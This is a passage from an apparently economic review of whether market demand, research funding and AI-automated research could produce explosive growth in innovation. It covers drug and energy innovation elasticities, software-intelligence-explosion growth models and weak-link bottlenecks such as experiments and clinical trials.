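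If the elasticity of innovation with respect to market size is e, a market ten times larger multiplies innovation by 10 to the power e. That is a factor of about 1.8 for an elasticity of 0.25, 3.2 for 0.5, and ten for one. An elasticity of four would give 10,000 times as many new drugs, so Acemoglu and Linn's larger figure can only describe the modest population shifts they observed. None of these studies observed every market growing tenfold, and even the low elasticities may not hold over such a range.

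The strength of the economic feedback loop depends heavily on whether the elasticity is nearer to 0.25 or to one. At 0.25, a market must become 16 times larger to double the amount of innovation. Larger sales would then add somewhat to the growth from automated research, but they could hardly drive explosive growth by themselves.

### Money for research

Experiments with research funding test technology push more directly, because funding changes while the number of customers stays the same. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay and colleagues, 2019) studied grants from the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research. The agency's rules for ranking proposals sometimes gave one research area more money than another with equally good proposals. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents by private companies. Those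 companies had not received the grants, so the knowledge must have spread from the scientists who had.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared energy start-ups that narrowly won a US Department of Energy grant with those that narrowly missed one. An early-stage grant roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital and increased its patents and revenue. The firms mostly used the money to build prototypes, and the grants helped most when firms were short of cash. Such firms evidently needed funding as well as a promising market, because they could not otherwise pay for the work needed to reach that market.

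Military budgets are another source of variation because they rise and fall with wars and politics. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen used changes in defence research to predict how much government money each industry received. When government funding rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by about 5%. This is strong evidence that public money can add to private research, but it isn't a pure case of technology push. As in Project Hindsight, the government may also be the customer, so a company with a research contract may expect to sell it the weapon later.

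The evidence from the largest public programmes is weaker. *Reversing the Incredible Shrinking Energy R&D Budget*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that efforts such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme coincided with higher private research spending. But a growing economy or general enthusiasm for technology could have raised both public and private spending.

### The rate and the direction of innovation

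The rate of innovation is how much people invent in total, and its direction is how they divide their efforts among products. Economic growth depends mainly on the rate, but most natural experiments with markets measure direction because they compare products affected by a market change with unaffected ones. In such a comparison, a researcher who moves from one group to the other counts as a response to demand, even though total research has not changed.

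Suppose that 100 researchers work on two diseases, 50 on each, and that the market for one disease doubles. Ten researchers move to that disease, so 60 now work on it and 40 on the other. The ratio between the two has risen by 50%, and an economist comparing them would calculate an elasticity of about 0.58. The elasticity of total research is zero, because there are still 100 researchers.

Acemoglu and Linn warn readers about this limit. Their main calculation removes anything that affects all drugs in the same period, so it can only compare categories with each other. When they left out that step, the elasticity for non-generic drugs fell from about 4 to 0.22, and for drugs with new active ingredients it fell to 0.41. Other trends also affected the total number of drugs over those decades, so these aren't clean estimates of the total response, but they suggest that it is much smaller than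 the main result. The 0.23 that Dubois and colleagues found also comes from comparing types of drugs within the same periods, so the elasticity for all drugs together could be lower still. Popp's measure is energy's share of all patents, which would not change if inventors in every field doubled their output.

Redirecting research can even reduce the total number of inventions. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), from the American think tank ITIF, cites a study in which a 10% rise in fuel prices increased clean innovation by 10% and reduced innovation in dirty technologies by 6%. If inventors had previously produced 100 clean inventions and 300 dirty ones, they would now produce 110 and 282, or eight fewer altogether, though the change may still be excellent for the climate.

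Household appliances show the same pattern. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner sold by the retailer Sears became much cheaper but hardly more efficient. Over the next decade, it became much more efficient at about the same cost. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins (1998), in *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*, linked a quarter to a half of the efficiency gains in the products they studied to rising energy prices. In the version they published in 1999, they found that energy prices affected what manufacturers improved but not the overall rate of innovation.

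In *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, Popp and Newell (2009) examined whether earlier surges in energy research in American industries drew money from other research. Industries that did little energy research, such as food and textiles, did not cut their research spending, so the money did not come from them. In industries that did a lot of energy research, such as oil refining and transport equipment, total research spending did not rise along with energy research, which suggests that companies cut other projects. The statistical method was rather weak for this purpose, but patent data from individual firms partly support the result. Alternative energy firms produced fewer other patents when they produced more energy patents, but car companies did not.

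In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition* (2025), Dugoua and Gerarden used changes in natural gas prices to study which inventors respond when clean electricity becomes more valuable. Most of the extra patents came from people who were already inventing clean technologies. New inventors accounted for a smaller share of the extra patents than they usually do of clean patents, and few of the extra patents came from people who had worked on fossil fuels. Existing inventors apparently produced more, which is better for the rate of innovation than simply redirecting research would be. But a response that relies on a small group of experienced people cannot grow very far, so Dugoua and Gerarden stress policies that increase the supply of clean inventors.

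Among the market experiments, Finkelstein's vaccine study provides the best evidence that demand can increase total research. Trials for the comparison diseases kept rising after the policies, with no sign that companies had taken money or staff away from them. Finkelstein argues that this is because clinical trials mainly need finance and volunteers, and companies could find more of both. She accepts that the supply of scientists may be hard to expand in the short run, which could be why she saw no clear increase in earlier-stage research. Her comparison also leaves out other kinds of drugs, so it can't rule out that companies moved money from those. The defence study found that when public funding rose, companies hired more research staff rather than only paying existing staff more. Redirection therefore seems to be common but incomplete, and its extent seems to depend on how easily the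 supply of scarce inputs can expand.

### Adding AI researchers instead of moving people

If research is redirected because researchers are scarce, AI systems that do research should reduce that redirection. In the example of the two diseases, a company could add ten AI researchers to the disease with the larger market and leave all 50 people working on the other. The total would rise from 100 researchers to 110. Elasticities that now measure changes in the direction of innovation would come closer to measuring changes in its rate.

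In economic models of climate policy, the estimated benefit of demand for clean technology depends heavily on whether new energy research is assumed to displace other research. Popp and Newell describe a model by William Nordhaus (2002) in which the supply of research labour is fixed, so each new energy project displaces another project and demand for clean technology adds little to overall welfare. A model by Buonanno and colleagues (2003) assumes no displacement and finds a stronger effect. Automated research would make the assumption of fixed labour less accurate. It might also relieve the shortage of experienced inventors that Dugoua and Gerarden found, if AI systems were good enough to do those inventors' work.

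However, AI researchers need computing power. When all the available chips are in use, a company that runs more AI systems on diabetes has to take chips from other work, so effort is again redirected rather than added. This limit probably weakens more over several years than over several months, because factories can produce more chips. A new chip can also work on any subject, whereas training a scientist takes many years and mostly prepares that person for one field.

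Adding researchers would not remove the other causes of low elasticities, since companies may still duplicate each other's work and the easy discoveries in a field may still run out. In Popp's account of energy research, returns can fall in one field without falling everywhere, because researchers can move to more promising fields. If companies added AI researchers to every field at once, they would use up the easy discoveries in all of them, leaving fewer neglected fields to move to. A natural experiment that enlarges a single market cannot detect this effect.

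The experiments also changed demand more for some products than for others. When Medicare pays for flu vaccines, taxpayers have less to spend on other things, so growth in the vaccine market may be partly offset by smaller markets for other products. AI systems can make it possible to expand research on one product without taking scientists from others, but the extra spending on that product would still have to come from spending on others unless total spending grew. Demand can therefore raise the rate of innovation across the whole economy only if total spending grows.

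Inputs other than researchers may also become scarce. Finkelstein thought that companies could easily find enough volunteers for a few dozen additional vaccine trials. We can infer little from this about what would happen if AI systems proposed ten times as many vaccines. Each would need a trial, at a cost of about $16 million in 1999 prices, and years of testing before approval.

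## Growth models of automated research

Economists use growth models to work out what would happen if every field gained researchers at once, because no natural experiment of this kind has occurred. The results depend on a few elasticities, and much of the disagreement is about their values.

### Software that builds on itself

Let S be the level of software, measured by how much useful work an AI system does with a given amount of computing power. In the simplest model, progress depends only on the software that already exists:

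dS/dt = S^(1−β)

In the equation dS/dt = S^(1−β), S is the level of software, dS/dt is how much it improves per year, and β is the strength of diminishing returns to research. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, S^(−β). If β is positive, the growth rate falls as software improves. If β is zero, the growth rate is constant, so growth is exponential. If β is negative, the growth rate rises as software improves, and growth is hyperbolic.

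The table shows the three cases for software that starts out growing at 10% a year.

| β | Growth rate once S has risen tenfold | Growth rate once S has risen a hundredfold | Time to rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 32% | 100% | 18 years |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 46 years |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 1% | 180 years |

In the first row, S becomes infinite after 20 years, only two years after it reaches a hundred times its starting level.

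Nobody has good evidence for a negative beta. Other industries show diminishing returns, and the software studies that Cunningham and colleagues review find that past progress in software was not enough to make further progress accelerate. If software progress does accelerate explosively, the cause must be growth in the amount of research.

### Adding researchers, then AI researchers

The ideas production function that Jones introduced in 1995 adds research effort, R:

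dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

The exponent λ is the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research effort. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. With a fixed number of researchers and a positive β, growth slows down. Growth stays steady only if research effort grows just fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, in which case software grows λ/β times as fast as research effort.

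This ratio is called the returns to research effort, r. If r is 1.4, doubling the research effort eventually multiplies the level of software by 2^1.4, or about 2.6.

Suppose now that AI systems can do all the research, and that the number of chips is fixed. If one AI researcher needs 100 chips, a company with a million chips can run 10,000 of them. If better software cuts the requirement to 50 chips, the company can run 20,000. Research effort has doubled because software has doubled, so R is proportional to S, and the equation becomes:

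dS/dt = c × S^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. This has the same form as the first equation, with β − λ in place of β. Growth is therefore hyperbolic when lambda is greater than beta, which is the same as saying that r is greater than one. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, so his r and the ratio λ/β have different values, but both are above one in the same cases.

As Ord recounts, Jones suggested in 1995 that technology had kept growing despite diminishing returns because it had allowed the population to grow, and with it the number of people who could do research. That feedback loop takes generations, but automated research could shorten it because software can be copied as soon as it is finished.

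The number of AI researchers could also be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. On a test of AI research tasks, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a plausible range, according to Chan and colleagues, of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that an AI system as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

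The weakest step in the derivation is the claim that R is proportional to S. It holds if software improves by needing less compute to run, because the same hardware can then run more copies. But much of the progress in AI has come from systems becoming more capable, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Unlimited copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that struggled to write a coherent page, would presumably discover very little. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so where that led to faster progress. This is reasonable if the first AI researchers can do the whole job. If they can't, adding copies may achieve much less than the equation implies.

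### Estimates of the returns to research effort

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared its growth with estimates of how quickly software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold for an explosion.

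The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval was entirely above one only for language models, at about 1.07 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields had lower bounds of 0.73 and 0.38.

Chan and colleagues used the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate after full automation. They started from recent evidence that software improvements alone halve the computing power needed for training about every 4.5 months. Because λ − β is 0.39, each halving would take about 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

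The same equation gives infinite software less than two months after progress has sped up tenfold. The model must fail by then, which is a reason to treat the 17-month figure with caution.

The calculation is also sensitive to lambda. A lambda of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers find ideas 2.6 times as fast, which contradicts the usual view that each researcher becomes less productive as more are added. Ho and Whitfill call such estimates unrealistic, but they hope that r, the ratio of lambda to beta, is more reliable than either exponent, since the data cannot pin down each one separately. But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between lambda and beta as well as on their ratio. If lambda were 0.7 and beta 0.5, r would still be 1.4, but the tenfold acceleration would take about 31 months instead of 17.

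Counting papers about language is a poor way to measure research effort because it leaves out work in other fields that language models rely on, such as the computer vision research that inspired residual connections, a design feature of modern models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget since late 2022. Over that period, computing grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of language-model software about threefold. With computing given two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method also leaves out the academic research that OpenAI draws on. University research effort has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise r.

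Both methods measure what happened while computing power was growing rapidly, whereas a software intelligence explosion has to work with a fixed supply. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if experiments need computing power and AI adds only researchers, their estimates should be cut by about two-thirds, which puts all of them below one. How large the cut should be depends on how well researchers can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got opposite answers to that question from two reasonable versions of their model.

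Other errors could make estimates of r too high or too low. Some software improvements help only at large scale, so part of what looks like software progress may be due to more chips, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a system to use tools, which makes them too low. The current estimates are not strong evidence that r is above or below one, but they show that diminishing returns in other industries do not rule out a software intelligence explosion.

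Even if r starts above one, it must eventually fall, because there is a physical limit to how much useful work a chip can do. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models software research with a fixed stock of computing power and assumes that, after AI has automated the research, efficiency could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. At the recent pace of about one factor of ten a year, counting growth in both software and computing power, that would be 6 to 16 years of progress. An explosion within these limits would still be an enormous change, but its size would depend on the limits rather than on the infinite growth in the equation.

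### Hardware and the rest of the economy

Software is only one of the technologies that AI can improve. Better chips run more AI researchers for the same money, and a richer economy can buy more chips. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) analyses several such feedback loops together. It tabulates the elasticities that measure how strongly each technology or stock of capital speeds up the growth of every other one. Growth is explosive if the table's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the loops, exceeds one.

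A simplified version of the condition can be worked by hand. Let AI labour be the product of software quality, hardware quality and the amount of capital invested in chips. Suppose that AI does a fraction f of the tasks in some activity and people do the rest, and that a 1% increase in AI labour raises the total effort in that activity by f%. With lambda set to one and the human workforce fixed, growth is explosive if:

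f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_Y + f_A/((1−α) × β_A) > 1

The first term is the software loop. If AI labour grows by 1%, software research effort grows by f_S%, and dividing by beta gives the resulting growth in software. With full automation, this term is r, so the condition includes the earlier one as a special case. The second term is the same loop for hardware.

The other two terms are economic feedback loops. The term f_Y is the fraction of ordinary production tasks that AI does. As AI labour grows, output grows, and the economy spends part of the increase on more chips, which run more AI labour. The last term represents AI research on technology in general, which raises productivity and therefore output. It includes alpha (α), capital's share of income, because the extra output also pays for more machines and buildings, which raise output again.

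Davidson and colleagues use a beta of about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the whole economy. A smaller beta means a stronger loop. With these values, doubling research effort eventually doubles the level of software, improves hardware 32-fold and raises the productivity of the whole economy by only 25%. If capital receives a third of income, the condition gives the thresholds that Davidson and colleagues report. The last column shows the results with a hardware beta of 0.4.

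| Where AI automates a fraction f of tasks | Strength of the loops | Fraction needed | Fraction needed if hardware's beta is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research only | f | About 100% | About 100% |
| Hardware research only | 5f | 20% | 40% |
| Software and hardware research | 6f | 17% | 29% |
| Everywhere | About 7.5f | 13% | 20% |

These thresholds are surprisingly low because of hardware, which contributes 5 of the 7.5 in the last row because progress in chips has responded so strongly to research. Doubling hardware's beta raises the thresholds by half or more, even though hardware would still have the mildest diminishing returns of the three technologies.

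The economic loops contribute about 1.5. If nobody reinvested any of the extra output, the threshold for automation everywhere would rise from 13% to 17%. On these numbers, explosive progress in AI depends much less on growing sales than on continued progress in chips. Chip spending would still have to continue at the old rate. AI that worked only on software and hardware research would not raise output in this calculation.

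These thresholds are not comparable with Anthropic's figure of 26% for its own research and development. The hardware thresholds refer to research that designs and manufactures better chips, whereas an AI company's research is mostly on software. Software research on its own would need to be almost fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration suggests that AI companies are still below the point of self-sustaining acceleration, even for the software loop alone.

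Knowing that a threshold has been crossed is also little help in predicting when anything dramatic would happen. In the simplest hyperbolic equation, the time until the growing quantity becomes infinite is one divided by the product of the starting growth rate and the amount by which the exponent exceeds one. If growth starts at 5% a year, this takes 400 years with an exponent of 1.05 and 40 years with an exponent of 1.5.

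In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, the model reaches a singularity, the date at which its quantities become infinite, in about six years. The time is presumably so much shorter because software and hardware already improve far faster than 5% a year. But in the equations, every improvement takes effect immediately. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use better software almost at once. The hardware loop, which does most to lower the thresholds, is therefore also one of the slowest. If a new generation of chips takes two years to design, make and install, only three generations fit into six years.

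Ord argues that if the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop, has a fixed minimum, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Growth therefore cannot become infinite by that date, however large the improvement in each round, though it could still be extremely fast. Such a delay matters more for a six-year forecast than for whether growth eventually accelerates.

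### The assumption that output is reinvested

Davidson and colleagues assume that the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output. Investment therefore doubles when output doubles, whether or not anyone expects to profit from it. Cunningham and colleagues make much the same assumption, with 1% more output raising annual investment in computing power and data by 1%.

Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration has three parts, which must add up to more than one:

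- **Core loop:** more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms.
- **Training loop:** more capable AI raises output, which pays for more data and more computing power for training, and these make AI more capable again.
- **Research loop:** the higher output also pays for experiments and for running more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms.

The training loop could in principle sustain acceleration even if AI did no research, because a richer economy buys more computing power and data.

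The assumption about reinvestment matters only for the second and third parts. Let η (eta) be the elasticity of investment with respect to output. The one-for-one assumption sets η to one. If it takes another value, the stocks of computing power and data grow η times as fast as output in the long run, and the condition becomes:

core loop + η × (training loop + research loop) > 1

Suppose, for illustration, that the core loop has a strength of 0.6, the training loop 0.3 and the research loop 0.2. With η at one, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates. With η at 0.8, the sum is exactly one, and with η at 0.7 it is 0.95, so growth slows down. An η of 0.7 means that when output rises tenfold, investment rises only fivefold, so a fairly modest shortfall in investment is enough to make growth slow down instead of accelerating.

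The result depends on how much of the total comes from the core loop. If the core loop's strength alone exceeds one, AI progress accelerates regardless of η. If the core loop has a strength of 0.2 and the economic loops add up to 0.9, the sum is again 1.1, but η must exceed 0.89 for progress to accelerate. Weak reinvestment is therefore a serious objection to forecasts in which sales pay for ever more computing power, but it hardly affects forecasts of a software intelligence explosion.

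Whether the condition holds depends on whether the reinvested share falls as output grows, not on its initial size. An economy that always invests 10% of its output in computing power accumulates it more slowly than one that always invests 20%. But η is one in both, so either both satisfy the condition or neither does. The lower share delays an explosion but does not prevent it.

η is the elasticity of spending with respect to revenue, so it can't be taken from studies of market size that count new drugs, such as the one in which Dubois and colleagues found an elasticity of 0.23. Drug companies' spending may rise in proportion to their revenue (η = 1) even though the number of new drugs rises less. In a growth model, lambda and beta should capture the rising cost per drug, so lowering η as well would count it twice.

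There are better reasons to doubt that η equals one. Competition could push down the price of AI services, so users gain while the companies that buy the chips earn little more. Households might also spend a growing share of their income on things that add nothing to AI. In both cases, output could keep rising while investment in computing power grew more slowly.

η may well be above one currently, since outside investors can raise spending on AI faster than output grows. But spending on AI cannot outgrow output indefinitely. If it starts at 1% of output, it can grow fiftyfold before reaching half of output, even if the economy isn't growing. After that, it can't grow much faster than the economy. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit among the best arguments against acceleration, quoting the phrase "run out of GDP" to describe it.

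Cunningham and colleagues also allow a much narrower interpretation of the model, in which output is the revenue of a single AI company. One company can spend its growing revenue on chips without making them much more expensive. They consider it obvious that this is already happening. The loop could accelerate AI progress even if it had little effect on the whole economy. But some of a company's new revenue may come from customers who leave a rival, which then has less to spend, so the loop may be weaker for the industry than for one company.

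GATE, a model published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025, calculates the division of output between consumption and several kinds of investment that gives households the greatest benefit over time. Investment in computing power and AI research raises the share of tasks that AI can do, which raises output. The reinvested share can therefore rise when expected returns from automation are high. It can also fall, because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have a reason to consume more now.

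This means GATE doesn't need to assume a value for η, but it still assumes there will be buyers. As in the models with a fixed share, households consume whatever the economy does not invest and always benefit from consuming more, so a shortage of buyers can't arise.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

All of these models depend on some link between better AI and higher output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI capabilities to show how that link might fail. Narrow capabilities help with AI research, such as finding faster algorithms, while broad capabilities raise economic output. The core loop needs only narrow capabilities, so AI could become dramatically better at improving algorithms while the economy grew at its usual pace.

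They find this plausible because computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems. An AI system can test a new algorithm thousands of times and measure the result, but it may get little useful feedback on how well it has managed a building site or reassured a patient. Data could pose a similar problem. If broad capabilities depend on records of real work that companies have to collect slowly, better algorithms alone won't supply them.

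In the equations, this appears as a fall in the elasticity of broad capabilities with respect to algorithmic efficiency. Suppose the core loop is strong enough that each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 23%. If each doubling also cuts the elasticity by 29%, the growth rate of broad capabilities is multiplied by 1.23 × 0.71, or about 0.87. Algorithmic efficiency then grows at an increasing rate, while the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by about 13% with each doubling of efficiency.

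In practice, the division would probably be less clear. Mathematics and most programming are also easy to check, so some parts of the economy would benefit from narrow progress while others barely changed. An AI system built to do well on research benchmarks might also discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which would remove much of the data problem in other kinds of work. Narrow progress could therefore become broad, but the models don't estimate how long that would take.

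The split also affects the economic loops. If better AI adds nothing to output, the training and research loops have a strength of zero, and only the core loop remains. A narrow acceleration would then have to run on computing power that AI companies already owned or that investors bought for them, since there would be no growth in sales to justify buying more.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that, for practical purposes, one could define broad capabilities by their economic value, which makes output proportional to them. But this definition combines the quality of the technology and users' response to it in a single number. Suppose that an AI system could do the accounts of every small firm in a country, but only a tenth of the firms use it. Its broad capability, measured by economic value, is low, although the system may be excellent. Persuading more firms to use it would raise that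 measure much more than improving the algorithm would. The model can therefore show that weak links between AI research and output would prevent explosive growth, but not whether the links are weak because of the technology or because of the demand for it.

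## Models with inputs that AI does not speed up

Most of the models discussed so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough AI researchers can make up for anything each does badly. Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this assumption implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

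The history of computing is another reason for doubt. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the person using it is not 100 million times more productive. He explains that most work includes weak links, which are tasks that computers do not speed up. Economists also call this idea "O-ring theory", after the faulty rubber seal that caused the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

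### The weak-link formula

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built weak links into a growth model. They divide production into many tasks, each done by people or by machines. If r(i) is the amount of work done on task i, total output R is:

R = [average of r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they assume is below one. If σ is 0.5, both exponents equal −1. Suppose there are two equally important tasks and the amount done of each is 1, so R is 1. If a machine raises the first amount to 100, the average of 1/100 and 1 is 0.505, and R rises to 1/0.505, or about 1.98. R stays below 2 however much of the first task the machine does.

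The people who used to do the first task can now help with the second, which doubles the amount done and raises the limit from 2 to 4. More generally, if AI provides unlimited work on a share α of research tasks and people concentrate on the rest, research effort can reach at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times its level with people alone. The table gives this limit for several values of σ.

| Share of tasks that AI does | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
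|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, from the GATE model, for the main estimate and allows for values from 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the limit for 90% of tasks would be about 760,000 times, so the formula is not very informative until someone has measured σ.

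Weak links are very restrictive when AI does half the tasks, and much less so when it does nearly all of them. But technology rises less than in proportion to research effort. With the beta of 3.1 that Davidson and colleagues use for the whole economy, 27 times the research effort would eventually make the economy only about 2.9 times as productive.

Aghion and colleagues use the same formula to explain why two centuries of automation have not made growth accelerate. Machines make some goods very cheap, so the share of total spending on those goods falls and the share on tasks that people still do rises. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. The economy approaches full automation, yet growth is steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of all income.

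### AI research with fixed staff and computing power

Tadepalli applies the formula to AI research, assuming that the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. AI can then improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

A software intelligence explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold research back. If only capability improves, a company with enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers still has 10,000 of them, and has to spread them over more tasks. Tadepalli expresses the two conditions as ratios of growth rates:

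- **Efficiency:** growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort > 1
- **Capability:** rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ [(1 − σ) × growth in research effort] > 1

The capability condition means that each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double the limit set by the human tasks.

To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli pooled four estimates of how quickly AI systems come to need less computing power for the same result. The pooled rate is about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of their logarithms is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

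Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it. The length of tasks that AI completes half the time has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and better software accounts for an estimated 46% of the growth. The lengths of 96 METR tasks suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work. These estimates give a capability ratio of 3.45.

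On these estimates, weak links are the smaller obstacle. Even with σ at zero, the same data would give a capability ratio of about 1.35. But the 95% intervals are 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so either condition could fail. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. That figure depends heavily on efficiency, for which the highest of the four estimates is 13 times the lowest. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

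The capability estimate also makes the strong assumption that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it. Choosing between two research directions may take an experienced scientist ten minutes, but AI could still be bad at it. METR's tasks may not be representative either, because a test can only include tasks that somebody can score. If the tasks that hold research back are short but hard to score, the human-only share is shrinking more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

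### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, although Tadepalli names it as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. The two versions of Whitfill and Wu's model gave conflicting results on whether researchers can replace experiments. Their estimates of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labour and computing power range from zero, which means the two are strict complements, to above one, which means they are substitutes.

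Suppose that all the computing power, roughly two-thirds of research spending, goes on experiments, that the number of chips is fixed, and that AI researchers become free and unlimited. The weak-link formula then gives these results:

| σ between researchers and experiments | Largest possible increase in research |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Unlimited |

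Whitfill and Wu's range covers the whole table, so their evidence cannot settle whether experiments would prevent a software intelligence explosion.

Reasonable arguments support both ends of the range. A larger team can choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early and test ideas on small systems first. Testing on small systems works if the results carry over to large ones. If an idea has to be tested at nearly full size, a million extra researchers would mostly be waiting for the same chips.

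### Laboratories, clinical trials and waiting time

Outside software, many research tasks are physical. To design a cancer drug, researchers must identify a mutation, work out the structure of a protein, and then test compounds in cells, animals and people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget among such tasks to make the fastest progress. He assumes that people initially do half the tasks and account for two-thirds of spending, with the other third going to machines, buildings and materials. With σ at 0.5, he obtains the following limits.

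| What improves | Largest possible increase in progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-human tasks become infinitely productive | 1.44 times |
| All of the non-human tasks become infinitely productive | 2.25 times |
| The same, and AI takes over 25% of the human tasks | 4 times |
| The same, and AI takes over 90% of the human tasks | 225 times |

Progress can become ten times faster only if AI takes over at least about half of the human tasks. Above that share, automating more tasks can partly make up for less productive machines, and vice versa. Machines must become about 100 times as productive if AI takes over 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80%.

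The figure of 225 is too high for most laboratories because it applies only if microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. If AI improves only half of the non-human tasks, the other half still accounts for a sixth of the original costs, and Jones's formula gives about 18 times instead of 225. Even if AI did all the human tasks, the limit would be 36 times.

Benjamin Jones supports his choice of σ with a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found a value of about 0.5 in the median field. That study measured how a team's quality depends on its different members, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. Jones also points out that his computer takes a minute to invert a single large matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This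 shows that improving one task is not enough, but it doesn't show what would happen if most tasks improved together.

The limits should vary widely between fields. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Benjamin Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did all the work that isn't physical, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. In the 2025 formula, a limit of 15 means that AI can't improve tasks that make up about a quarter of research costs, and a limit of three or four means that those tasks make up half or slightly more. Jones also points out that these bottlenecks can occur both within each field and when the economy combines the results. For instance, living much longer requires progress against cancer, heart disease and dementia, so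 curing only one of them would add less to lifespan than might be expected.

Waiting time also limits how much AI can speed up research. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Peer review can add years, and finding willing reviewers now takes months.

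But long trials delay results without limiting how many projects can run at once. If companies start ten times as many eight-year trials, ten times as many will finish eight years later, provided there are enough patients, doctors and money. Long trials slow progress more when each one depends on the results of the last, because only three eight-year trials can then fit into 24 years.

AI could also make a fixed number of trials more productive. If one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds and better predictions raise this to three in ten, approvals triple without any trial becoming shorter. Jones's model allows for this only if choosing drugs and testing them can partly substitute for each other. The scope for substitution probably varies by disease. When nobody understands a disease well enough to predict what will work, trials are the main way to find out.

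### Weak links in past automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used American data to estimate how much weak links have mattered. They divided the work of several industries into tasks and estimated when machines took over each one. By their count, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

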